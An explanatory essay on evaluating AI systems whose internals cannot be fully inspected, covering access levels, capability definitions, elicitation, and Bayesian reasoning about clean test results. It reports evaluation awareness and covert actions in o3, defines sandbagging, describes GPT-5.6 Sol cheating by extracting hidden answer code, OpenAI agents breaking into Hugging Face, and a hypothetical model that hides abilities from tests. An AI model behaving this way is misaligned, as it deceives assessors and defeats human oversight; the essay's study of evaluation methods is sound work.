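# Assessing an AI system whose internals cannot be fully inspected

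## What an assessor can see of an AI system, and why some of it stays hidden

An AI assessment is a study of what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave and what harm its use could cause. Developers assess their own systems, and government institutes and independent organisations also assess some of them, most often in the weeks before release. The assessor, or whoever acts on the assessor's report, then decides whether to release the system to the public, release it under restrictions or examine it further. Restrictions might include offering it only to a few selected customers or filtering its answers. If people already use the system, the developer can also withdraw it.

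An assessor sees only some of an AI system's answers, and perhaps part of the computation that produced them, and has to judge the rest from that. How much the assessor can conclude depends on what can be observed and why the rest is hidden.

### What a language model consists of

Most of these systems are large language models, programs that take in text and continue it. The program first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of *layers*, often dozens. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its *weights*, which are numbers set during training, applies a few simple operations and passes the results to the next layer. A large model has many billions of weights, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The numbers the layers compute are called *activations*,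 and they differ with every input.

After the last layer the model has a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token, so a 500-token reply takes 500 rounds.

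Many recent models write out reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text influences the answer because later tokens depend on it. It is also by far the easiest part of the process to read. But the design doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning matches everything that happens in the activations, and the model can compute steps that never appear in the text.

Someone who holds the weights can print out every one of these numbers for any input. With ordinary software, that kind of access would be nearly enough to understand the program, because a programmer wrote each instruction for a reason that another programmer can usually work out. Training, rather than a programmer, produced the model's weights by adjusting them repeatedly until its predictions improved, and the result came without labels to explain what the numbers mean. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*,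 Dario Amodei repeats a remark by Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

A model's activations are hard to interpret partly because only a few of them stand for one thing. When Anthropic's researchers looked at individual units in language models, they found some that responded to a recognisable word or concept, but the great majority responded to many unrelated ones. In what is called superposition, the model represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a combination of units and letting the combinations overlap. Because the same unit takes part in many combinations, a reader can learn very little from a single activation of, say, 3.7.

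Researchers can undo some of the mixing. Amodei describes a case in which they traced how a model answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The internal pattern for Dallas activated the pattern for Texas, which together with "capital" led to Austin. This explains how the model reached its answer, but when Amodei wrote, researchers working by hand had found only a small number of such pathways, and he expects that a model contains millions.

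### Levels of access

An outside assessor often sees much less than the full set of numbers. The argument that this is too little for serious work goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* by Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024). They borrowed two terms from software testing: *black-box access*, where the assessor can only send inputs and see outputs, and *white-box access*, where the assessor can work with the whole system. *Grey-box access* covers the partial views in between. They also added *outside-the-box access*, which means documents, code and data that explain how the developer built the system and how people will use it.

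Authors draw the line between grey-box and white-box access in different places. Casper and colleagues treat any further training of the model ("fine-tuning") as a white-box technique. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on the assessor's own data as grey-box access, and keeps "white-box" for full access to the internals and the freedom to choose the training objective. It is simplest to call access white-box whenever the assessor can read or change the model's internals (its weights and activations) or train it further.

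| What the assessor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Setting questions and tasks, and searching by trial and error for prompts that bring out harmful answers |
| Chain of thought and output probabilities | Telling a refusal from a real failure, and measuring how likely an answer is without waiting for it to turn up |
| Activations and gradients | Looking for internal signs of a concept, and calculating which changes would push the model towards a given behaviour |
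| Permission to train the model | Bringing out abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed |
| Documents about how the developer built and tested it | Aiming tests at likely weak points, and checking the developer's own claims |

Access to a model's output probabilities can greatly reduce the amount of sampling an assessor needs. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer one time in a thousand. An assessor who asks a thousand times and only reads the replies has about a 37% chance ($0.999^{1000}$) of never seeing it. An assessor who can see the probabilities can calculate how likely the answer is by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens, at least if the answer has a fixed wording.

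A gradient gives, for each number in the model or its input, how much a chosen result would change if that number moved slightly. An assessor who wants to know whether any prompt will make the model comply with a dangerous request can use gradients to guide the search, whereas with black-box access they would have to guess at prompts.

Guessing is a poor method because there are so many possible inputs. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ different prompts of only twenty tokens. A model may also have a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, and an ordinary set of test questions is unlikely to contain that trigger. Tests from outside can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but finding no failure does not prove that there is none. Casper and colleagues conclude that a finite number of queries gives no guarantee about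 a black-box system unless the assessor adds further assumptions.

*Black-Box Access* illustrates what inspecting a model's internals could add with the example of a model that may flatter its users' political views. From outside, an assessor can only collect conversations and look for flattery. With access to the internals, the assessor can try to train a classifier to tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do it, the model probably lacks the information it would need to flatter either side. This is better evidence that the model doesn't flatter users politically than a set of inoffensive conversations, provided the classifier was good enough to find the information if it was there. Casper and colleagues call such methods imperfect and describe thorough analysis of large models as an open challenge. Their case against relying on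 outputs alone seems to me stronger than their case that the available alternatives provide assurance.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more trust in tests from outside. They regard black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have. They value it because any behaviour an auditor observes in the outputs is certainly the system's own, the same test works on systems built very differently, and the developer does not have to reveal trade secrets. They think further access should depend on the hypothesis being tested. Much of the disagreement about access goes away once that hypothesis is explicit. An auditor can find out whether a hiring tool favours one group of applicants on average by sampling applications and counting the outcomes. But sampling is a weak way to find out whether any input at all makes a model help with a weapon, so the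 argument for deeper access fully applies in that case.

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access, which they relate to the "appropriate" access that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires. Access Level 1 combines black-box access with basic information about the model. Even this level includes the chain of thought, versions of the model without safety training and the option to switch off filters. Level 2 adds output probabilities, fine-tuning and details of the developer's own tests. Level 3 adds activations, gradients and full internal reports. The code also treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, whereas outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

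In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private. That began to change in November, when OpenAI agreed to let Goodfire, a company that specialises in reading models' internals, analyse its models during training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that the main audience for this work is its own researchers, and thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The public will therefore learn only part of what Goodfire finds.

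### Four causes of resistance to inspection

An AI system can be hard to inspect for four different reasons, and sometimes more than one applies. Each reason calls for different inferences about what the system can do, so an assessor has to know which ones apply.

**The internals are readable but not understood.** In Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, Anthropic's researchers identified over 30 million *features*, combinations of units that each correspond to a recognisable concept. Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more. If the total is a billion, the researchers had found about 3%, but that total is an estimate, so the true share may be lower or higher. More permission would not have helped them, because they worked on their own company's model and could already read any number in it.

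**The developer withholds access.** METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has unusually broad access to Anthropic's systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models (the plan of their layers and connections). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company does not publish everything that bears on safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. People at the company understand at least some of the withheld information, and the company could decide to share it with the assessor.

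**The system behaves differently under test.** An assessor with full access to the outputs may still get a false picture from them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment with OpenAI's model o3, whose chain of thought sometimes included speculation that it was being tested. When the experimenters removed such passages, the rate of covert actions (roughly, hidden departures from what the model was supposed to do) rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. In both cases o3 took fewer covert actions when its reasoning mentioned a test, though the sizes of the two effects are hard to compare because the starting rates are far apart. Researchers call a model's recognition of a test *evaluation awareness*. They call it *sandbagging* when a model performs below its capability in a way that misleads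 the assessor.

**The system is no longer available.** An assessor who doubts a published score cannot rerun the test on the same model if the developer has since shut that model down. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to keep access to a model after newer versions replace it, so that others can replicate results and developers cannot simply pick their best runs. The problem can also arise before release, because developers keep changing a model while evaluators test it, and the released version may differ from the one tested.

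Earlier versions of an AI system matter too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the final version could not have caught this, because the incident arose much earlier in development. To find out what went wrong, an assessor needs the saved copy of the model from that stage. If the developer has not kept one, the assessor has only logs and transcripts.

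## What it means to say that a system has or lacks a capability

Most assessments are ultimately about whether a system can do a particular thing, such as break into a company's network. That depends on how much help it gets. A language model that fails a hacking exercise after a one-line request may pass it with better instructions, a debugger and fifty attempts. So a test result means little until the assessor decides how much help a system can get and still be said to have the capability.

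A *capability* is what a system can do under some stated amount of help and effort, whether or not it usually does it. *Elicitation* is the use of that help to bring out the system's best performance, and the stated amount is the *elicitation budget*. It covers prompts, tools, the number of attempts, computing power and any further training. If $B$ is the set of all set-ups that the budget allows and $e$ is one of them, the model's capability at a task $X$ is its success rate in the best set-up:

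$$C_B(X) = \max_{e \in B} P(\text{success at } X \mid e)$$

The assessor also chooses a threshold, say 50%, above which the model counts as able to do $X$.

Some researchers replace the maximum in this formula with an average. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a model as having a capability if its performance, averaged over many questions and prompt wordings, is well above a baseline. That suits a developer who wants to know what ordinary customers will get. But attackers keep whichever prompt works, so the maximum is the better measure for dangerous capabilities.

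The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". (They take no view on whether models really try anything.) This explains why a model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfil it. They identify a model by its weights and architecture, so a fine-tuned copy is a different model. But an assessor deciding whether to publish the weights should also consider what the model could do after any training its likely users could afford, because anyone who downloads the weights can train it further. That training budget needs a limit, since enough training could teach a large model almost anything, and the claim would no longer be about the model under assessment.

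### Propensity and observed performance

A *propensity* is what a system tends to do when it is free to choose. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the difference from capability mathematically. For capabilities they take a standard formula from educational testing:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

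Here $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the task, and $a$ sets how sharply success rises as ability passes difficulty. More ability always helps. With a propensity, too much can do as much damage as too little, so their second formula has a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$:

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

In this formula, $\theta$ is the strength of the propensity, and $A$ rescales the curve so that it peaks at 1. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless system takes the 1% chance of $500, and a timid one takes the certain $10. Both choose badly, but that doesn't have to mean either is bad at arithmetic.

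Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed six families of models towards one extreme or the other of a propensity. They used deliberately easy questions, so that lack of ability could hardly explain a wrong answer. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on new tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone. A model can therefore fail a task because it has the wrong propensity or because it lacks the ability, and its score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

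Observed performance is the success rate in the set-ups that the assessor ran, and it often falls short of capability. A filter that blocks dangerous answers lowers performance without changing what the model can do, which is why Charnock and colleagues warn that safeguards on a commercial product can obscure the full extent of the model's capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, says that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation method is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

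### Hard cases for the definition

A model that succeeds at a task once in 1,000 attempts may not have the capability to do it. Some chance of success can't be enough, since even a program that picks tokens at random has some chance of printing a working computer virus. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates tasks that a model practically never solves from tasks it solves reliably, with an unstable region between them, and limits the term "stable capability" to the reliable ones to exclude lucky guesses.

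That is too strict for someone assessing danger. A model that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000 attempts ($1 - 0.999^{3000}$). If the task is to write software that breaks into a test machine, the attacker can run every attempt and keep the one that works, so the model is useful to anyone who can pay for 3,000 attempts. It is nearly useless if checking each attempt takes weeks in a laboratory. The budget therefore has to include both the number of attempts and the time and money needed to recognise a success.

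Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of AI models on 68 open mathematical problems. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varying set-ups, Astra solved three more. It succeeded in two of four attempts at one of them and in one of three attempts at each of the others. These successful attempts cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so whether Astra "can" solve the three problems depends on how much someone is willing to spend.

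The requirement to use Lean also affects the result. When an OpenAI model resolved a different Erdős problem, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model could find a proof, run out of money while translating it and score zero. The test measures discovery and translation together, so a failure doesn't show which ability the model lacked.

A model may also succeed only with particular tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of instances of a common type of memory error in software. When Project Naptime gave the same model new *scaffolding*, the software around a model that supplies it with tools and organises its work, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Whether the model had the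 capability therefore depends on whether the scaffolding is counted among its available resources. To inform a decision about release, the assessor needs to know whether the model's users can get or build that scaffolding.

In another hard case, a model knows the facts but can't carry out the steps. It might recite everything in a laboratory manual and still be unable to plan an experiment. A multiple-choice exam mostly measures stored knowledge, so it would overstate such a model's ability. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, suggests a way to locate the failure. The tester measures how often the model succeeds at a step without help, then when given correct answers to the earlier tasks the step depends on, and then when given wrong ones. If correct answers raise the success rate sharply, the model was failing at the earlier tasks, but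 if the rate stays low, it can't do the step itself.

Errors can also accumulate. A model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time completes the procedure only 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). A user who checks the work after every step could do much better. Harding and Sharadin therefore separate what a model can do from what people can do with it. For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that couldn't create it alone.

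### How far a score depends on the set-up

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number a human needs. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports two best scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both scores come from the same model and games, but with a different *harness*, the software that presents the game to the model and passes its moves back. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

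| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness than it did at maximum effort in the Standard one. The reason is probably memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and finds that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an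 interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra are consistent with this finding.

The 99.9% is a better guide to what customers will be able to do, because OpenAI uses the same two settings in its products. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. Comparing a score from one setup with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain over Sol.

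How an evaluator scores the answers can matter just as much. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*: the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. Its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol ran into trouble because Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with that harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. From the same tests, METR (2026) calculated three time horizons:

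| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If METR counts a cheating attempt as a failure, it treats Sol as unable to do a task that Sol might have solved honestly. If it counts the attempt as a success, it credits Sol with work that Sol didn't do. Discarding the attempts leaves several of the most informative long tasks without any data. Sol's propensity to take shortcuts has therefore spoiled the measurement of its capability, and no scoring rule can recover what it would have achieved honestly. The cheating did show some ability, since getting at hidden source code takes skill.

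METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, and part of it came from OpenAI, whose model METR was assessing.

### Why a failed test gives only a lower bound

An assessor can show that a system can do $X$ by finding one set-up in which it does. The claim that it cannot do $X$ covers every set-up in the budget or, if no budget is stated, every prompt, tool and training method that anyone might try. Each test therefore gives a lower bound on the maximum in the formula, apart from sampling error, but no test gives an upper bound.

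Barnett and Thiergart use this asymmetry to argue that evaluations should not be the main way of making sure AI systems are safe. They start from the premise that a success conclusively establishes a capability, but this is true only if the assessor has ruled out shortcuts and checked the result. A program that consisted only of a table of the right answers to the test questions would get full marks and be unable to answer anything else. A real model can come close to this if its training data contained the test, or if it copies the answers as Sol did.

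The Erdős problems come close to that ideal because nobody had a solution to copy when Epoch AI chose them in August 2026. This advantage won't last. People or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and later models may be trained on those proofs.

Barnett and Thiergart's next premise is that performance depends on elicitation and that evaluators have no principled way to know whether they have reached the best possible result. This seems right. The jump from 5% to 71% came from new scaffolding around an existing model, and nothing in the original test would have shown how much better the model could perform. They add that models can learn from material in their prompts. A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might therefore learn what it lacks while working on the task.

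A failed evaluation may, on its own, be good evidence that a system lacks a capability, even if it can't prove the capability is absent. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the test would have found the capability if it were there. A failure with a method that has repeatedly brought out hidden abilities in similar models should count for more than a failure with a single prompt.

But this reply assumes that the model treats test inputs as it treats other inputs. In an artificial example where this fails, a model recognises test questions and routes them to a harmless component, while using its full abilities on everything else. Its test answers would be identical to those of a harmless model, and more questions that it recognised as tests wouldn't distinguish the two. The assumption is usually safe for a weak model, but less so for one that might recognise a test and underperform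 on purpose.

### Claims with a stated limit

Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle settle a narrower question, whether a certain group of people can misuse a model. Evaluators would need to be better than those people at eliciting dangerous capabilities, but they wouldn't need to find everything the model could ever do. A developer can give evaluators an advantage, such as a version without safety training or permission to fine-tune. That advantage disappears if someone steals the weights, and Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations very probably fall short of this standard even without theft. The argument also doesn't apply to a system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit.

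For misuse, an assessor can support the claim that a particular kind of user, with a given budget, will not be able to do something with the system before a given date. For example, the claim might be that a person without training in biology, using the public product and spending less than $1,000, will not get a workable protocol from it in the next six months. The claim needs a date because someone may publish better scaffolding.

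METR's report on an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, limits its conclusion in a similar way. It calls the model a low-risk incremental improvement with respect to two threats, the automation of AI research and AI systems replicating themselves outside human control. It also says the model brought no risk-critical changes in architecture, training incentives or available resources. METR's best estimate of the model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The top of that range matters most here, because a claim that the model lacks a capability has to hold even if the best estimate is too low.

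*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out what a full argument of this kind requires. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, works out how someone could cause unacceptable harm with the system, then designs simpler "proxy tasks" that the system would have to manage to carry out those plans. The system must fail these tasks even after training on them, and the developer must show that such training reliably brings out the ability. The system must also stay incapable for as long as it is in use, and the red team must be about as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the system are. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which applies this approach to cyberattacks, starts with the risks that demand the least sophisticated capabilities, since harder attacks are less of a worry if a model can't manage those.

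An assessor can argue that a model lacks a capability by showing that it lacks a prerequisite. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) recommends drawing a graph of which capabilities depend on which others. The assessor still has to establish that the model lacks the prerequisite, but the prerequisite is usually easier and safer to test. Failure at an easier task is also less likely to be the result of poor elicitation. For example, a model that can't find an error in twenty lines of code, even after extensive training on such errors, is unlikely to discover new ones in an operating system.

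*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reviews objections to a safety case that used a test of stealth to argue that a model couldn't get around human oversight. The weak point is the assumption that evading oversight requires human-level stealth, since a model might instead use abilities that humans lack. The test was also deliberately less realistic than actual use, and two claims in the safety case relied on the same testing method, so a single flaw could undermine both. According to the paper, there are strong reasons to drop the inability argument there and rely on safeguards that control what the model does.

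Even if $Y$ is a true prerequisite for $X$, testing for $Y$ may not give early warning of $X$. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a single improvement in elicitation methods could bring out both at once, so a developer who waits for $Y$ to appear first may get no notice. The user may also supply a prerequisite that the model lacks. A model that can't operate laboratory equipment can still help a trained technician who only needs the plan, so a test of $Y$ can rule out the risk from novices but not from experts.

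## How far a clean result should lower suspicion

When a system fails a test for a capability, an assessor can calculate how much less likely it is that the system has that capability. The same calculation applies to a reading of the system's internal activity. The test and the reading are both *scans*, procedures that examine some but not all of a system's behaviour or internal activity. A scan gives a *clean result* when it reports no sign of what the assessor was looking for.

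The arithmetic starts from the *prior* $p$, the probability the assessor gave to the capability before the scan. It also needs two facts about the scan. Its *sensitivity* $s$ is the probability that it reports the capability when the capability is present, and its *false-positive rate* $f$ is the probability that it reports the capability when the capability is absent. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then gives

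$$P(\text{capability} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the system has the capability and the scan misses it. The denominator is the total probability of a clean result, which adds the probability that the system lacks the capability and the scan correctly finds nothing.

In an invented example, an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a certain dangerous capability, and runs a scan with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 200 would have the capability, and the scan would catch 120 of them and miss 80. It would also wrongly flag 80 of the 800 models that lack the capability and pass the other 720. Of the 800 clean results, 80 would come from models that have the capability, so a clean result lowers the probability from 20% to 10%. Of the 200 positive results,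 120 would be correct, so a positive result raises the probability to 60%.

The prior matters a great deal. After the same clean scan, an assessor who started at 50% would still be at 31%, and one who started at 5% would be at 2.3%. The result multiplies both assessors' odds by the same factor, $(1-s)/(1-f)$, here 0.44. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by 0.44 gives about 1 to 9, or 10%. This factor depends only on the scan, so people who disagree about the model can still agree on its value.

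### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false as a general rule. The philosopher Elliott Sober examines it in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), a paper on fossils and other cases. He uses the law of likelihood, under which an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable. A clean result has probability $1-s$ if the capability is present and $1-f$ if it is absent, so it favours absence whenever $s$ is greater than $f$.

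Sober's main example, the search for a fossil intermediate between two living species, shows how weak the evidence from a failed search can be. Finding an intermediate is strong evidence that the species share an ancestor, but failing to find one is only very weak evidence that they don't. Few animals leave fossils, so the search would probably fail whether or not the species share an ancestor.

A scan can be lopsided in the same way. If its sensitivity is 5% and its false-positive rate is 0.1%, a positive result would raise the assessor's suspicion from 20% to 93%, while a clean one would lower it only to 19%. The levels of suspicion after each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is, must average to the prior. In the running example, a 20% chance of ending at 60% and an 80% chance of ending at 10% average to 20%. A clean result therefore can't lower suspicion much if the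 scan nearly always comes back clean.

With the prior at 20% and the false-positive rate at 10%, the results depend on sensitivity as follows:

| Sensitivity | After a clean result | After a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 27% | 17% | 40% |
| 60% | 10% | 60% |
| 90% | 2.7% | 69% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 71% |

At a 10% detection rate, the scan goes off equally often whether or not the capability is there, so neither result is evidence either way. Below that rate, a clean result should slightly *raise* suspicion. This could happen if models with the capability were also better at looking harmless.

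The false-positive rate matters much less when the result is clean. In the running example, cutting it from 10% to zero would lower the probability of a problem only from 10% to 9.1%.

### Coverage

Most scans examine only part of a system. *Coverage* is the share of the relevant inputs, tokens, layers or internal content that a scan examines. Suppose a scan examines 30% of the relevant places and detects 90% of what lies there. Its sensitivity is $0.3 \times 0.9 = 27\%$, and with the usual false-positive rate a clean result lowers the assessor's suspicion only from 20% to about 17%. Using a perfect detector in the same places would lower it to 16%, while doubling the coverage with the old detector would lower it to 11%, so this assessor should spend the next month increasing coverage.

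Multiplying by 30% assumes that a sign of the capability is as likely to lie in one place as in another. Choosing the places to examine at random would justify this assumption, but assessors seldom do that. They read the layers they have tools for and ask about the dangers they have thought of. If they chose well, and there was a 70% chance that the sign would lie in the 30% they examined, a clean result lowers the probability that the system has the capability to 9.3%. If they chose badly, and the chance was only 10%, the probability is still about 20%. Coverage is 30% in both cases, so that figure alone is a poor guide to how far a clean result should lower suspicion.

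The calculation also assumes that the capability leaves a sign in only one place. If it left signs in five places, scattered independently, the scan would detect at least one of them 79% of the time ($1 - 0.73^5$), and a clean result would lower suspicion to 5.4%. How much a clean result should lower suspicion therefore depends partly on whether the ability is likely to show up throughout a system's behaviour, as fluency in French would, or only after one particular input, as a backdoor would.

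Sometimes nobody can state the coverage, because nobody has a full list of the relevant places. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model that has also been trained on genetic data and might notice biological threats that people miss. An evaluation could cover every known threat and still leave those out.

A developer can come close to randomly sampling ordinary use, as opposed to the worst that a determined attacker might try. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes real conversations with an earlier model, stripped of identifying details, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then check the replies for misbehaviour. Since the conversations are typical of actual use, the remaining gaps in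 coverage come mostly from the limited number of conversations and the limited sensitivity of the graders.

The study drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, but it excluded ChatGPT Enterprise customers, developers using the models through OpenAI's programming interface, the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates best represent the remaining traffic. The excluded traffic may well be the part that matters to an assessor worried about malicious software.

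### Three hundred clean runs

Repeating a test is the obvious way to make up for a behaviour that appears only occasionally. Suppose a system fails at some unknown rate $q$ and the assessor runs it $n$ times, independently, without a failure. The probability of such a clean run is $(1-q)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, set this probability to 5% and take logarithms:

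$$n \ln(1-q) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $q$, $\ln(1-q)$ is close to $-q$, so $q \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were 1% or more, a clean run of 300 would happen at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the rate is below 1%, which again depends on a prior.

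A rate of just under 1% would produce nearly 10,000 failures in a million uses. Even a system that fails once in 10,000 uses would pass the 300-run test 97% of the time and then fail about 100 times in a million. The assessor would need three million clean runs to bring the bound down to one in a million, and even that wouldn't rule out failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer produces one a day on average if it gets a million queries a day. The chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%.

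The sensitivity of a repeated test in the updating formula is $1-(1-q)^n$, which depends on how often the capability appears. Suppose the assessor who started at 20% uses a test in which every reported success is real, so that $f$ is zero. If the capability would appear in 1% of runs, 300 clean runs lower the probability to 1.2%, but if it would appear in one run in 10,000, they lower it only to 19.5%. The 300 runs are therefore good evidence against a capability that a casual user would soon find, and almost no evidence against one that an attacker would need thousands of attempts to elicit.

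### Why testing alone can't establish very low failure rates

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that a complex program meets such a standard.

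They assumed the most favourable test result, a program that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and an observer with no other information about it. If failures arrive at random at some constant but unknown rate, the probability that the program survives another $t$ hours is

$$P(\text{no failure for } t \text{ more hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

Setting $t = t_0$ gives a probability of one half. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is only 10%. For a 50% chance of another billion clean hours, the observer must first watch a billion, which takes about 114,000 years.

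Prior knowledge can help, but it has to do nearly all the work. Littlewood and Strigini describe the observer's prior belief with two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the survival probability becomes

$$\left(\frac{b + t_0}{b + t_0 + t}\right)^a$$

With $a = 1$, the observer gives the system even odds of surviving another $b + t_0$ hours, where $b$ reflects prior belief and $t_0$ is the length of the test. Someone who wants even odds of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must therefore give the system even odds of surviving 999,000 hours before the test begins.

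A good record gives only limited support for that belief. If a development method has succeeded in all $n$ of its earlier uses, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes in ten uses, that is 92%. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is generous, because it assumes the new product is of the same kind as the earlier ones, and they know of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs. The assumption is at least as doubtful for AI developers, who release new models precisely because they differ from the old ones.

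Fixing the failures found in testing brings diminishing returns, because the faults that show up often are fixed first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units of running time, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free hours from before the fix are weaker evidence that the repaired program is reliable. The same applies to a language model that its developer retrains between testing and release.

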